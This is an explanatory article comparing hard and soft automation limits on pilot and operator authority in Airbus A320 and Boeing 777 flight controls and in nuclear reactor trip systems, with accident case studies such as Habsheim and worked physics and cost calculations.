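# Hard and soft limits on human authority over automation in aircraft and nuclear reactors

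## What it means for automation to have the final say

Airliners and nuclear reactors both have automatic systems that step in when the machine nears a dangerous condition. On an aircraft, software usually called flight envelope protection compares speed, attitude and other measurements with set limits, and acts on the flight controls when the aircraft gets close to one. A reactor's protection system shuts down the nuclear chain reaction when a measured quantity passes a set value. Engineers have made different choices about what happens when the person at the controls and the automation conflict. On Airbus airliners with electronic flight controls, the pilot cannot exceed the limits while the protection is working. On the Boeing 777, the controls grow heavy at the limit, but a pilot who pulls or turns hard enough can exceed it. Reactor operators can order a shutdown themselves but cannot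 stop one once it has begun.

Few people now dispute that airliners should have such protection. *SE040*, an entry on the aviation safety site SKYbrary about a programme to reduce loss-of-control accidents, recommends that new designs guard against flying too slowly and banking too steeply, and accepts either Airbus's approach or Boeing's. The dispute is over whether the pilot or the software should have final authority. US aviation rules make the pilot in command "the final authority" on the operation of the aircraft. In *Pilot Authority and Aircraft Protections*, a paper for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union, Rogers (1999) asked whether that can be true when software limits the pilot's control. In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) argued that the human must have final authority only in some circumstances, because people overlook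 things, misread situations and react too late.

### Hard limits, soft limits and trips

Inagaki and Sheridan compared two ways for a car to intervene when its sensors detect a faster car coming up from behind and the driver starts to change lanes without noticing it. In one, the car ignores the steering input for a while and the driver cannot override this. This is a hard limit, which the automation enforces whatever the operator commands, for as long as the function is active. In the other, the steering wheel becomes slightly harder to turn than usual, and a driver who is sure of the manoeuvre can complete it by using more force. This is a soft limit, which the automation signals or enforces with resistance, and which the operator can exceed with deliberate effort.

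A trip ends the operation, whereas a hard or soft limit lets the operator continue. A household circuit breaker, for example, opens when too much current flows, and the circuit stays dead until somebody resets it. *Resetting Protective Devices*, part of a US operating guide for nuclear facilities, puts circuit breakers, fuses and reactor protection channels in one class. Under the guide, operators should find and correct the cause of a trip before they reset any of these devices.

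By definition, a hard limit holds only "for as long as the function is active." Airbus (2023) states that its protections survive any single system failure, but that certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. A pilot may fly for years with a limit they cannot exceed, and then have to fly without it when several systems fail.

### The physics behind the limits

A wing makes lift by meeting the air at an angle, called the angle of attack. Lift increases with this angle up to a critical angle, beyond which the airflow separates from the upper surface, lift falls, and the wing stalls. Load factor is lift divided by weight, expressed in g, and is a measure of how hard a manoeuvre stresses the aircraft. It is 1 g in level flight and rises when the pilot pulls the nose up sharply.

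The speed at which a wing stalls increases with the square root of the load factor, because lift at a given angle of attack increases with the square of speed. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight will stall at about 190 knots in a 2.5 g pull-up. A pilot pulling up to avoid a hillside may therefore stall before reaching the aircraft's structural limit, or reach the structural limit first, depending on speed. The flight envelope is the range of speed, attitude, angle of attack and load within which the aircraft can fly safely.

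In older airliners, cables ran from the cockpit to the hydraulic machinery that moves the control surfaces. Fly-by-wire replaces the cables with sensors on the pilot's controls, which send electrical signals to computers that turn them into commands for the surfaces (Bartley, 2001). The software in these computers lets designers add limits that would have been difficult to build into a mechanical system. *Boeing B-777* (Bartley, 2001), an engineer's account of that aircraft, uses "envelope protection" only for features that deter the pilot from exceeding a limit, and "envelope limiting" for features that prevent it. Most other writers use "protection" for both.

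A reactor makes heat by splitting atoms in a chain reaction. In a trip, control rods enter the core, absorb neutrons and stop the reaction. (The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's glossary entry *Trip, reactor* gives "trip" as the term for a scram in pressurised water reactors, but many engineers use the two words interchangeably.) The fragments of the split atoms remain radioactive and keep releasing heat after the reaction stops. Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* puts this heat at roughly 7% of the earlier power immediately after shutdown, so a reactor that was running at 1,000 megawatts still produces about 70. Touran (2011) gives 6–7%, falling below 1% within a day. Even 1% would be 10 megawatts, so the core still needs cooling.

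### Four powers inside "final authority"

People easily talk past each other about who has the final say, as in an exchange that Aviation Today reported. John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, defended hard limits by comparing them to anti-skid brakes, which stop the aircraft better even though the pilot isn't in control while they are working. Rogers replied that pilots work the brakes with their own feet and can shut off the anti-skid. Both were right, but Lauber was talking about who controls the action while it is under way, whereas Rogers was talking about who can remove the function.

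The term "final authority" covers at least four separate powers: starting a protective action, blocking it before it takes effect, stopping it once it has begun, and switching off the protective function altogether.

| Power | Airbus, protections active | Boeing 777, normal mode | Reactor trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start the action | Computers | Computers | Automatic system or operators |
| Block it | Nobody in the cockpit | Pilot, with extra force | Operators, only through bypasses designed for set plant conditions |
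| Stop it once begun | Nobody in the cockpit, while the limit applies | Pilot, with extra force | Nobody; it runs to completion, and operators reset it afterwards |
| Switch the function off | No single switch | Pilot, with a guarded overhead switch | Staff, in parts and under strict controls |

On an aircraft, blocking a limit and stopping it are nearly the same, because the limit acts continuously for as long as the pilot pushes against it. A reactor trip is a discrete event, so nuclear rules can treat blocking it and stopping it very differently. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s 2016 guide to reactor instrumentation recommends that a protective action continue to completion even if the condition that triggered it has passed. The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission's *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions* called for the same when operators start the action by hand.

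Nuclear plants use the terms "veto", "bypass" and "override" inconsistently, according to *Safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The guidance defines a veto as a temporary suspension of equipment for a planned job such as maintenance, and an override as an operator's manual action to prevent an automatic one. ONR tolerates vetoes under strict control, but advises that nobody should be able to override the systems that shut a reactor down.

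The power to override automation can be of limited use without the power to turn it off. Some aircraft have a stick pusher, a device that shoves the control column forward when sensors indicate a coming stall. Rogers describes earlier designs in which the crew could overpower a malfunctioning pusher but could not disable it, so they had to keep pulling back against it and could do so only while their strength lasted. On the Embraer EMB-145, by contrast, one button on the yoke disconnects the pusher, the autopilot and the elevator trim.

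### Two ways for protection to be wrong

A protective system can fail to act when it should, which is a miss, or act when nothing required it, which is a spurious action. ONR similarly calls a component fault dangerous if it wholly or partly disables the safety function, and safe if it leaves the function intact or triggers it. A fault is safe only with respect to a particular hazard. ONR's example is a seat belt buckle that tends to stay shut when it fails, which protects the passenger in a collision but traps them if a fire follows.

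Designers can trade spurious actions against missed dangers by changing how many sensors must agree before the automation acts. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three independent sensors gives a false alarm on 1 in 100 occasions when all is well and misses 1 in 100 real dangers. If any one sensor can trigger the action, the spurious action rate is about 3 in 100 and the miss rate is one in a million. If all three must agree, the spurious action rate is one in a million and the miss rate is about 3 in 100. Requiring two out of three makes both rates about 3 in 10,000, which explains much of the appeal of majority voting.

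The assumption that sensors fail independently is weak. Rogers reports cases in which lightning welded both of an aircraft's angle-of-attack vanes, so both sensors gave the same kind of bad data at the same time. Rogers heard this from Boeing's flight test director, who was not a neutral party on hard limits, but the mechanism is plausible, and a vote between the two vanes would not have caught the error.

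Hard and soft limits share the same sensors, and Inagaki and Sheridan worked out what follows from that. In the lane-change case, let *d* be the probability that the computer detects the driver's manoeuvre, *u* the probability that it recognises an unsafe road as unsafe, and *f* the probability that it takes a safe road for an unsafe one. Let *b* be the probability that the driver gives up on feeling the wheel stiffen. Then:

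- a hard limit prevents the accident with probability *d* × *u*;
- a soft limit prevents it with probability *d* × *u* × *b*;
- either one intervenes wrongly against a safe lane change with probability *d* × *f*.

The hard limit prevents more accidents whenever some drivers would push on regardless, and it makes exactly as many mistakes as the soft one. When the soft limit wrongly resists a lane change, the driver can push a little harder and change lanes anyway. The hard limit can't be overridden, which matters a great deal if the driver was changing lanes to escape something worse. In the simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers accepted automatic braking well but did not fully accept the hard block on lane changes, even when the computer made no errors.

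### Why a safe state changes the price

A safe state is one in which people can leave a system for a long time without further action. A reactor's safe state is shut down and cooled, and a trip takes it most of the way there. At worst, a spurious trip normally wastes money and wears out equipment. The IAEA adds that needless actions may require further safety actions and may teach operators to disregard valid signals. ONR points out that every unneeded shutdown leads to another start-up, a more dangerous mode of operation. These harms are much smaller than those of a missed shutdown, so designers err toward tripping. NRC (2007), in guidance for reviewers of reactor designs, advises that the trip system should typically fail into the tripped state.

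Under the same guidance, failed components in much of the reactor's other emergency equipment should stay as they are, presumably because a pump or valve that operates at the wrong moment could do harm. This caution is needed because the fuel keeps producing decay heat after a trip stops the chain reaction, so the plant still depends on equipment continuing to run.

An aircraft in flight has no safe state. It needs lift, control and eventually a runway, and automation that intervenes wrongly may take one of these away. If automation lowers the nose to escape a stall that isn't happening, the aircraft loses some height at cruising altitude, but close to the ground it may not have enough height to recover.

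Automation can do as much harm by wrongly refusing a command as by making a wrong movement. At Warsaw in 1993, an Airbus A320 landed on a wet runway in very poor conditions and began to skim on the water. To stop pilots from using reverse thrust and other braking devices in the air, its software locked the devices until there was weight on both main wheels. There wasn't enough weight, so the software treated the aircraft as still flying, and by the time the devices became available, too little runway was left. Rogers took this as proof that designers cannot foresee every contingency and that a manual override should therefore exist. The accident proves the first point, but one accident cannot show whether an override would do more good than harm, because that depends on how often pilots would use it wrongly.

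### A test for disagreements

*Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes choosing between a person and a machine by expected value. The method uses each one's rates of misses and false alarms, the benefits and harms of right and wrong decisions, and the prior probability of a failure. Final say matters only when the two disagree, so a narrower version is enough to assign it, comparing how often each is wrong in those cases and how much harm each error does.

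Let *p* be the share of disagreements in which the machine is right. Let *H* be the cost when the human prevails and is wrong, and *M* the cost when the machine prevails and is wrong. The machine should have the final say only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *M*.

An example with invented numbers shows why the side that is right more often should not always have the final say. An aircraft has a hard limit on load factor, and on 1,000 occasions a pilot pulls for more than the limit allows. In 990 of them the pull is needless, and exceeding the limit would cost 1 unit in inspection and repairs. In the other 10, only the harder pull would clear high ground ahead, and losing the aircraft would cost 500 units. If the machine always prevails, the total cost is 10 × 500, or 5,000 units. If the pilot always prevails, it is 990 units. The machine is right 99% of the time, but with these costs it would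 have to be right in more than 99.8% of disagreements to justify giving it the final say.

The result is fragile because it could reverse if a pilot's needless pull sometimes led to the loss of the aircraft. Rogers wanted a button giving the pilot an extra half g, and Lauber objected that it could take a pilot "from an incipient stall right into a stall". Physics partly supports Lauber, since going from 2.5 to 3 g raises the stalling speed by almost 10%. Suppose that one needless pull in a hundred ended with the loss of the aircraft. The average harm from a pilot's error would rise from 1 unit to about 6, the total harm from letting the pilot prevail would be about 5,900 units, and the hard limit would be the better choice.

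A soft limit complicates the calculation because its resistance stops some pilots from exceeding it. If it stopped 80% of the pilots who were mistaken and only 10% of those who were right, the original total would fall to about 700 units, better than either extreme. That result depends entirely on frightened people recognizing within a second or two whether they are right to exceed the limit.

The test also leaves out disagreements that the automation prevents. In 1985 a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power on one engine over the Pacific, slowed, rolled over and fell from about 40,000 feet to 9,000. The aircraft reached 5 g in the recovery and lost parts of its tail, but the crew landed safely at San Francisco. Pilots who want to be able to exceed 2.5 g cite the case, but it does not show that a gentler recovery would have failed. Lauber replied that on an Airbus the low-speed protection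 would have given up altitude to keep speed, so the dive would not have started.

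## The Airbus A320: controls that refuse commands beyond the limits

Lauber's reply about the China Airlines dive was based on the design of the A320, which Airbus put into service in 1988. It was the first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, and Airbus has built hard limits into every new airliner since.

### Why Airbus wanted hard limits

The main advocate of the system was Bernard Ziegler, a former fighter pilot who joined Airbus as chief test pilot in 1972 and later headed its engineering. According to *A fly-by-wire future*, an article from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, he needed only half an hour in the early 1980s to persuade Airbus's chief operating officer, Roger Béteille. Airbus then fitted an older A300 with a sidestick and computers that gave it the A320's planned handling and limits, and airlines sent pilots to try it. Ziegler, who was not a neutral witness, told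 FlightGlobal that every one of them liked it.

In *A Tribute to Bernard Ziegler*, Malinge (2021) writes that Ziegler expected envelope protection to reduce accidents in which pilots lose control. Malinge, Airbus's safety chief, had worked for Ziegler. Lauber gave Aviation Today similar reasoning, saying that most fatal accidents involved either loss of control or flight into the ground, so Airbus considered what fly-by-wire could do about both. An airline pilot can rarely exceed 1.25 g in an entire career, and Lauber saw no sense in letting such a pilot enter an unfamiliar regime for the first time in an emergency.

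Airbus also argued that hard limits give the pilot more usable performance. In a conventional aircraft, a pilot who suddenly sees a hillside has to pull hard enough to clear it but gently enough not to stall. An A320 pilot can pull the stick all the way back and hold it there. Airbus' *Tuning of Low Speed Protections* (2023) tells crews to do this whenever they suddenly need the aircraft's best manoeuvrability. Aviation Today reported Airbus' view that pilots who do so lose less height than they would flying by hand, and added that 100 feet often decides whether people survive such accidents. The article gives no test results for either claim. The first is plausible, though, because a computer that measures angle of attack directly should hold the wing near its maximum lift more steadily than a frightened pilot can.

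Many pilots took this differently. *Anatomy of a Miracle*, Langewiesche's (2009) *Vanity Fair* article on the Hudson River ditching, reports that Ziegler talked openly of an aircraft so easy to fly that it would be nearly pilot-proof. The French pilots' union despised him for it, and he had to live under police protection. He did little to calm the dispute. The blog Inner Airmanship (2019) quotes him telling airline pilots that flying was not supposed to be an adventure and that "your job is to manage the systems."

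### What happens when the pilot pulls fully back

Suppose an A320 is flying at 250 knots with its flaps in when the pilot sees high ground and pulls the sidestick to its back stop. The sidestick sends a signal to the flight control computers, which command hydraulic actuators to move the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes this path in its report on the Hudson ditching.

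At first, the computers treat the position of the stick as a command for load factor. Centring the stick commands 1 g, which keeps the aircraft on a steady path without the pilot having to trim. Pulling it fully back commands the maximum, 2.5 g. The computers compare the commanded load with the measured load and move the elevators until the two match. Ziegler used to compare the pilot to a coachman whose horses follow the road by themselves until there is a choice to make.

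The nose rises, the aircraft slows and the angle of attack increases. At a threshold called alpha prot, the computers switch to a different rule, under which the position of the stick sets the angle of attack itself. If *s* is the fraction of its backward travel that the pilot is using, from 0 to 1, then

commanded angle = alpha prot + *s* × (alpha max − alpha prot).

Alpha max is the highest angle of attack that Airbus allows, a little short of the stall. If the protection began at 12 degrees and alpha max were 15 (both figures are invented), pulling the sidestick halfway back would hold 13.5 degrees and pulling it fully back would hold 15. If the pilot let go, the aircraft would return to 12 degrees and stay there.

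Under the formula, the pilot cannot stall the aircraft by pulling back on the stick, because full back stick commands alpha max and no position commands a larger angle. In an older airliner, pulling the control column fully back deflects the elevators fully upward, even if that stalls the wing. The A320's elevators move as needed to hold the commanded angle, which can mean moving in the nose-down direction while the pilot is still pulling.

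During the pull, the speed brakes, panels that reduce the wing's lift, also retract if they were extended. At a threshold between alpha prot and alpha max, a function called alpha floor commands full thrust from both engines, whatever the position of the thrust levers.

Airbus sets these thresholds by flight test. Its pilots first stall the aircraft to find the critical angle, then fly steady and abrupt manoeuvres to tune the three values. The thresholds vary with flap position. The crew sees alpha prot and alpha max as speeds on the airspeed scale, where the top of an amber-and-black strip marks alpha prot and the top of a red strip marks alpha max. Pulling the sidestick fully back does not always bring the aircraft to alpha max. The NTSB notes that other software features can weaken the pilot's nose-up command before the aircraft reaches that angle, which became an issue in the Hudson ditching.

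### The limits in numbers

These are the main limits in normal law, the control law that applies when the system is healthy.

| Quantity | Limit | What the computers do |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g with flaps in; 0 to +2 g with flaps out | Cap the load that the stick can command |
| Pitch | 30 degrees nose-up, 15 degrees nose-down | Stop the nose from going further |
| Bank | 67 degrees, or 40 degrees during an overspeed | Roll back to 33 degrees if the pilot releases the stick in a steeper turn |
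| Speed | 350 knots or Mach 0.82, with a small margin above | Reduce the pilot's nose-down authority and raise the nose |
| Angle of attack | Alpha max | Hold the angle at or below it |

Some of these functions move the aircraft without a command from the pilot. In an overspeed, for example, the computers apply a constant nose-up order. If the pilot lets go of the stick, they also return the wings to level, whereas normally they would hold a bank of up to 33 degrees. *A320 Flight Controls*, a post on a pilots' forum that seems to reproduce the aircraft's manual, gives these details and the bank limits.

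The bank limit looks arbitrary but follows closely from the load limit. In a turn, the wings tilt the lift sideways, and only its vertical part holds the aircraft up. At a bank angle φ, that part is the lift times cos φ. For the aircraft to stay level it must equal the weight, so

load factor = 1 / cos φ.

A level turn requires a load factor of 1.19 g at 33 degrees of bank and 2 g at 60 degrees. At 67 degrees, cos φ is 0.391 and the required load factor is 2.56 g, just above the structural limit of 2.5 g. An A320 held at 67 degrees and 2.5 g therefore has enough vertical lift to support only about 98% of its weight, and it slowly sinks. The bank limit doesn't prevent any level turn that the load limit would allow.

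Designers add a 50% safety factor to the structure, so the aircraft should survive about 3.75 g. Rogers complained that the load limit prevents the pilot from using this extra strength even to avoid a mountain. But the wing can produce that much lift only at high speed. An aircraft that stalls at 120 knots in level flight could reach 3.75 g only above about 230 knots. A crew flying slowly on approach will reach the angle-of-attack limit first, so a higher load limit would not help them. Rogers's argument applies to fast aircraft close to high ground and to recoveries from dives.

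Alpha floor has to apply full thrust early enough to save the crew, but not so early that it surprises them in ordinary turns. The published reasoning for its threshold is in *Special Conditions* (1988), extra rules that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) wrote for the A320. The FAA wanted a pilot to be able to bank 25 degrees just after take-off, at the lowest approved climb speed of 1.13 times the stalling speed, without setting off alpha floor. A 25-degree bank raises the load factor to 1.10 and the stalling speed by 5%, which leaves the aircraft at 1.13 / 1.05, or about 1.076 times the stalling speed in the turn. Alpha floor therefore could not activate until the margin over the stall was down to about 7.6%.

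One commenter thought this too late and proposed a 20-degree bank instead, which would have let full thrust come on at a margin of 9.6%. The FAA replied that the earlier setting would leave an aircraft climbing on one engine with only about 4 knots to spare before the thrust came on, and that gusts could easily use that up. The commenter had also warned that Airbus might drop the function if the setting wasn't changed, but Airbus kept it.

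Alpha floor works from lift-off until the aircraft descends to 100 feet above the ground on approach. The computers then inhibit it, presumably because a pilot raises the nose to land and a burst of full thrust would carry the aircraft down the runway. The angle-of-attack limit stays active until landing, so in the last 100 feet the aircraft is still protected against a stall but gets no automatic thrust.

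### How regulators approved it

Existing airworthiness rules defined many speeds and tests relative to the stall, on the assumption that a pilot could stall an airliner. An A320 in normal law doesn't stall, so some of those tests made no sense for it. The FAA can issue special conditions for novel design features that the rules do not cover, and these conditions aim for the same level of safety by other means. European authorities, who had approved the aircraft in February 1988, used special conditions too. For some of the older requirements, Airbus switched off the stall protection in its test aircraft and stalled them.

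When the FAA invited comments, one commenter asked for a way to override the limits, citing studies in which pilots said they wanted one. The FAA declined, answering that the limits in normal law were wide enough for safe manoeuvring, that the A320 drops some protections after certain failures, and that a separate condition required the aircraft to be able to recover from abnormal attitudes. In its reply, the FAA did not estimate how often a pilot might need to exceed the limits or how often pilots with an override would misuse it, although the choice should depend on both.

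The FAA stated the risk more plainly in special conditions from 2023. It acknowledged that envelope protection can restrict manoeuvrability, and required that it not interfere with the manoeuvring a crew needs in an emergency. When Airbus brought out the A321neo XLR, a long-range relative of the A320, the FAA again had to write special conditions for its angle-of-attack protection and alpha floor, because the standing rules were still designed around devices that shake or push the control column.

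An approved limit may not always hold as designed. In 2019 the FAA issued a safety directive for two versions of the A320neo, the re-engined successor to the A320, after analysis and laboratory tests found that the angle-of-attack protection could become less effective. In certain configurations, particular manoeuvres by the crew could then pitch the nose up too far.

### How the limits lapse

After certain failures, the computers lack the data or working parts to enforce every limit safely, so they switch to simpler control laws. FlyByWire Simulations' *Normal Law Protections in the A320*, a guide for users of a simulated A320, describes which failures lead to which control laws.

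| Control law | Usual cause | Protection left |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No failure, or any single one | All of it |
| Alternate | Certain double or triple failures | Partial; the pilot can stall the aircraft |
| Direct | Mainly the loss of two or three inertial reference units, which sense attitude and motion | None |
| Mechanical backup | Loss of all electrical power | None; the crew has a trim wheel and the rudder pedals |

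According to AOPA, alternate law replaces the pitch and bank protections with cruder rules that tend to steer the aircraft away from very low and very high speeds. The pilot can override these rules, so the hard limit on angle of attack becomes closer to a soft one.

A switch from normal to alternate law can reverse the correct response to an emergency. In normal law, a pilot in trouble can pull the sidestick fully back and rely on the computers to prevent a stall. In alternate law, the same pull can stall the aircraft, as happened to Air France flight 447 in 2009. In its guidance on low-speed protection, Airbus therefore also instructs crews to begin the stall recovery procedure at once if a stall warning sounds, because the aircraft may have dropped into a law without protection. The crew then has only seconds to abandon the response that is correct in normal law, when something else has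 already gone wrong.

Crews can also cause this change themselves. Airbus' *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* explains that if a crew resets both flight augmentation computers at once, the aircraft temporarily loses normal law and its protections. These computers handle rudder functions, among other things. In one fault procedure, the crew resets them one after the other, and Airbus has reworded it to make clear that crews should not reset both together. Langewiesche wrote that a pilot can switch off the A320's fly-by-wire only by pulling circuit breakers, "which no fool would have done," and that may be true of the system as a whole.

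In December 2014, the crew of AirAsia Indonesia flight 8501 lost both computers while dealing with repeated alerts about the rudder. Their A320 switched to alternate law, rolled, climbed steeply and stalled, and all 162 people on board died. Being able to remove the limits is still valuable, because the computers may be acting on false data, as they were on Lufthansa flight 1829 a few weeks earlier. The A320 therefore has a kind of override, but it is indirect and removes several protections when the crew may want to remove only one.

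Since 2020, Airbus has been adding protections to its fly-by-wire fleet that narrow the conditions under which the limits disappear. One upgrade adds a maximum pitch angle in alternate law when the flaps are retracted. Another keeps the normal protections if both flight augmentation computers fail, though they may be less effective. As these upgrades spread, fewer crews will lose the limits, and crews will have less reason to expect the loss when it happens.

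### Air France 296 at Habsheim

The A320 had its first fatal crash within months of entering service. On 26 June 1988, Air France flight 296, a charter for a local flying club, was to make two passes over an air show at Habsheim in eastern France with 130 passengers aboard. According to Code7700's *Case Study Air France 296*, the crew planned to fly the first pass slowly at 100 feet with the landing gear down, and the second fast with the gear up.

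The crew inhibited alpha floor because a burst of full thrust would have spoiled the slow pass. The aircraft did not level off at 100 feet but sank to about 30, lower than the trees beyond the end of the runway, with its engines at idle and its speed still falling. The crew then commanded full power, but a jet engine needs several seconds to build thrust from idle. The aircraft settled into the trees, still under control and not stalled. Three passengers died, and the other 133 people on board survived.

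According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the French commission of inquiry named four causes: the aircraft flew very low, below the surrounding obstacles; it flew very slowly, and kept slowing towards its maximum angle of attack; its engines were at flight idle; and the crew applied go-around power late. The commission was unsure whether the crew had meant to go below 100 feet. If they had not, it thought they may have failed to take proper account of the instruments and spoken callouts that gave their height. The Aviation Safety Network also reproduces this last passage.

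Critics blamed the control laws instead. As the trees approached, the captain wanted to raise the nose, but the computers limited how far the elevators could move. If a pilot with direct control could have climbed over the trees, Habsheim would be a crash caused by a hard limit.

That is unlikely, because a wing at 5% above its stalling speed can produce lift of at most 1.05², or about 1.10, times the aircraft's weight. The extra tenth of a g would raise the aircraft about 15 feet in three seconds, and would shrink as the aircraft rose and lost speed. The A320 was already slowing towards alpha max, so its remaining margin was probably small, and pulling beyond alpha max would have gained little before the wing stalled. A few more feet might have changed how the aircraft struck the trees. Full power several seconds earlier would have helped far more than additional elevator, because the aircraft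 lacked thrust.

Forbidding the crew to inhibit alpha floor might not have prevented the crash, because the computers inhibit it below 100 feet during descent anyway. The ban would have helped only if the aircraft had reached the alpha floor threshold before descending through 100 feet. Defenders of the design can fairly add that pulling up hard at that speed in an older airliner could have caused a stall and a much worse impact.

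A less direct criticism of the protection is that it may encourage pilots to take risks. Few captains would take a conventional airliner full of passengers down to 100 feet and deliberately slow it to the edge of a stall. This crew could plan to do so because the computers would prevent the stall. Langewiesche remarks that pilots who hear that a design is safe "will go to great lengths to prove you wrong." A hard limit that encourages pilots to fly up to it loses part of its benefit, though one air show cannot establish how common this is.

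The argument over the crash lasted for years. A French court convicted the captain of involuntary manslaughter, while AOPA records allegations that somebody had tampered with the flight recorder or swapped it for another. The recorder was more important on the A320 than on an aircraft with cables, where investigators can infer roughly what the pilot was doing from the position of the elevators. On the A320, computers sit between the pilot's controls and the surfaces, so the FAA decided that recorders must store the movements of both. An organisation that had observed the Habsheim investigation asked for still more measurements. The request arrived late, but the FAA accepted nearly all of it before the aircraft's US approval in December 1988.

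### Limits on how, not where

The limits apply to how an aircraft flies. Airbus lists angle of attack, speed, pitch, bank, load factor and energy as the protected quantities. The list does not include the route or the height of the ground ahead.

On 24 March 2015, the co-pilot of Germanwings flight 9525, an A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf, locked the captain out of the cockpit and set the autopilot to descend from 38,000 feet to 100 feet. The aircraft descended steadily for about ten minutes and hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The controlled descent stayed within the aircraft's flight envelope, so the A320's protections did not intervene, and Boeing's soft limits would not have resisted it either.

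Ziegler had suggested going further. Around the time he retired in 1997, he told FlightGlobal that some airlines ordered pilots to obey a "pull up" command from the ground-proximity warning system even when they could see there was no danger. He asked why airlines that wanted unquestioning obedience didn't automate the pull-up. On the Germanwings aircraft, the warning system could only sound an alarm, which it did until impact.

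## The Boeing 777: controls that resist but can be overpowered

Boeing left more of these decisions to the crew than Airbus did. In a news release from the Farnborough air show, Boeing (2000) said that "pilots, not computers, should have final authority over an airplane". The 777, its first fly-by-wire airliner, had entered service five years earlier. Its computers could have enforced hard limits, but Boeing chose soft ones.

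The release was partly a sales pitch. Boeing pointed out that nine in ten pilots learn on a conventional wheel and column, and that training a pilot for the 777 cost 18 to 32% less than for competing aircraft. Making the 777 feel like older Boeings therefore had commercial value, apart from any effect on safety. Boeing also argued that people perform complicated tasks better under stress when they can feel what the aircraft is doing as well as see it.

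Boeing has not applied the principle everywhere. Rogers, who wanted Airbus to add an override, complained that the 777's software prevented crews from exceeding the thrust rating chosen by the airline, even in an emergency. In simulated wind shear after take-off, a 777 with a lower thrust rating lost an average of 380 feet, compared with 200 feet with about a fifth more thrust. On the later 737 MAX, software called MCAS repeatedly moved the tail against the pilots' commands.

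### Resistance, step by step

The 777's two control columns move together, so each pilot can see and feel what the other is doing. Motors called backdrive actuators also move the controls when the autopilot is flying. The bank limit works in the same way, with an actuator that moves the wheel. The wheel feels normal up to about 35 degrees of bank. Beyond that, the actuator pushes it back towards level, and if the pilot lets go, the aircraft rolls back to about 30 degrees. As Bartley explains, a pilot who wants a steeper turn has to push harder than the actuator. An A320 also rolls back when the pilot releases the stick in a steep turn, so the main difference between the two designs is the A320's fixed stop at 67 degrees.

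The speed limits are more complicated. An A320 in normal flight holds its path when the stick is centred, even if its speed changes. The 777 uses a rule that engineers call C\*U, which makes a change of speed noticeable through the column. In the textbook version of C\*, the pilot's pull commands a mixture of load factor and pitch rate:

C\* = Δn + (V₀ / g) × q.

Here Δn is the load factor above 1 g, q is the pitch rate (how fast the nose rises), and V₀ is a fixed speed, often about 240 knots. In a steady pull-up at speed V, Δn equals (V / g) × q, so pitch rate contributes more than load factor below V₀ and less above it.

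The U stands for a correction based on speed. The pilot sets a reference speed with the trim switches. If the aircraft slows below it, the computers lower the nose to regain the speed, and the pilot has to pull to stay level. Trimming to a lower reference speed removes the need to pull.

Near the stall, the pilot can no longer use trim to relieve the force on the column. The computers do not accept a reference speed below a set minimum, so a pilot who wants to fly slower has to keep pulling on a column that has become much heavier. They also do not accept a reference speed above the maximum operating speed, so a pilot who wants to fly faster has to keep pushing.

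If the aircraft continues to slow, a motor called the stick shaker shakes the column to warn of a stall. When the flaps are out or the speed is low, a mark on the pilot's display shows how far the nose can rise before the shaker starts. A pilot who keeps pulling back despite the force and the shaking can still stall the aircraft.

The 777 can also add thrust by itself. The autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers to control speed, switches itself on if the speed stays below a threshold for one second. Pilots call this "wake-up". Cox's *Automation exceptions and flight path management* puts the threshold at 8 knots below the reference landing speed with the flaps set to 30. Wake-up does not work in every autothrottle mode, and this became the central issue in the Asiana crash.

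Airbus may have had less freedom to choose soft limits than the dispute suggests. Rogers cites research by Boeing and Calspan, a flight research company, which found that increasing force works poorly as a warning on controls that move only a short distance. If so, Airbus's choice of a small sidestick largely committed it to hard limits. The research is hard to assess because it is unpublished and Boeing was Airbus's competitor.

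### Failures and the disconnect switch

Soft limits can disappear too. If the 777 loses all its air data, the computers switch to a secondary mode without envelope protection. If all three main flight computers fail, the aircraft enters direct mode, in which simpler electronics convert the pilot's control movements directly into commands for the control surfaces. The pilot can also select direct mode at any time with a guarded switch on the overhead panel.

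According to Bartley, each of the three computers contains three channels that check one another. For critical inputs such as height above the ground, the computers compare three sensors and use the middle value, which discards a single wildly wrong reading. If one sensor has already failed and the other two disagree by more than a set amount, the computers discard both. The crew can use the switch if bad data or a software error gets past these checks, but they have to recognise the problem first.

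Losing protection should surprise a 777 crew less than an A320 crew. A pilot can stall a 777 in any mode by pulling hard enough, so losing protection does not make a previously safe response dangerous.

Boeing used the 777 as the starting point for its later fly-by-wire aircraft. The 787's assistant chief pilot, Mark Feuerstein, told FlightGlobal that Boeing wanted the 787's flight deck to resemble the 777's, partly to keep training costs down. Boeing invited the international federation of pilots' associations to take part in the design. The 787 kept the soft limits and made two head-up displays standard. These displays show flight information on glass in the pilot's forward view. On the 777X, an enlarged 777, Boeing adopted the 787's larger screens and aimed for a common qualification for pilots of both families. That aim is a strong reason to keep soft limits, because a pilot who switches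 between the aircraft needs them to respond the same way in an emergency.

### The dispute over 2.5 g

The 777's protection is weakest for load factor. In 1999, Rogers found that the only warning a pilot got when pulling past 2.5 g was a gradual increase in column force. Airliners usually had no g meter either. Pilots who feared overstressing the aircraft might therefore recover from a dive too gently, while others might damage it without knowing how hard they were pulling. Rogers recommended warning pilots through the column or with a sound.

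Pulling harder in a dive can save a lot of height. If an aircraft pulls out at a constant speed V and a constant load factor n, from a dive at an angle γ below the horizontal, the height it loses is

h = (V² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)].

An aircraft pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 350 knots loses about 930 feet at 2.5 g and about 520 feet at 3.75 g. These figures leave out the time needed to build up the load, but 400 feet could easily be the difference between recovering and hitting the ground. Rogers also describes a simulated upset in a Boeing 727 in which the pilot reached 3.5 to 4 g, lost more than 5,000 feet and recovered less than 5,000 feet above the ground. With a 2.5 g limit, the recovery would have used up much of the remaining height.

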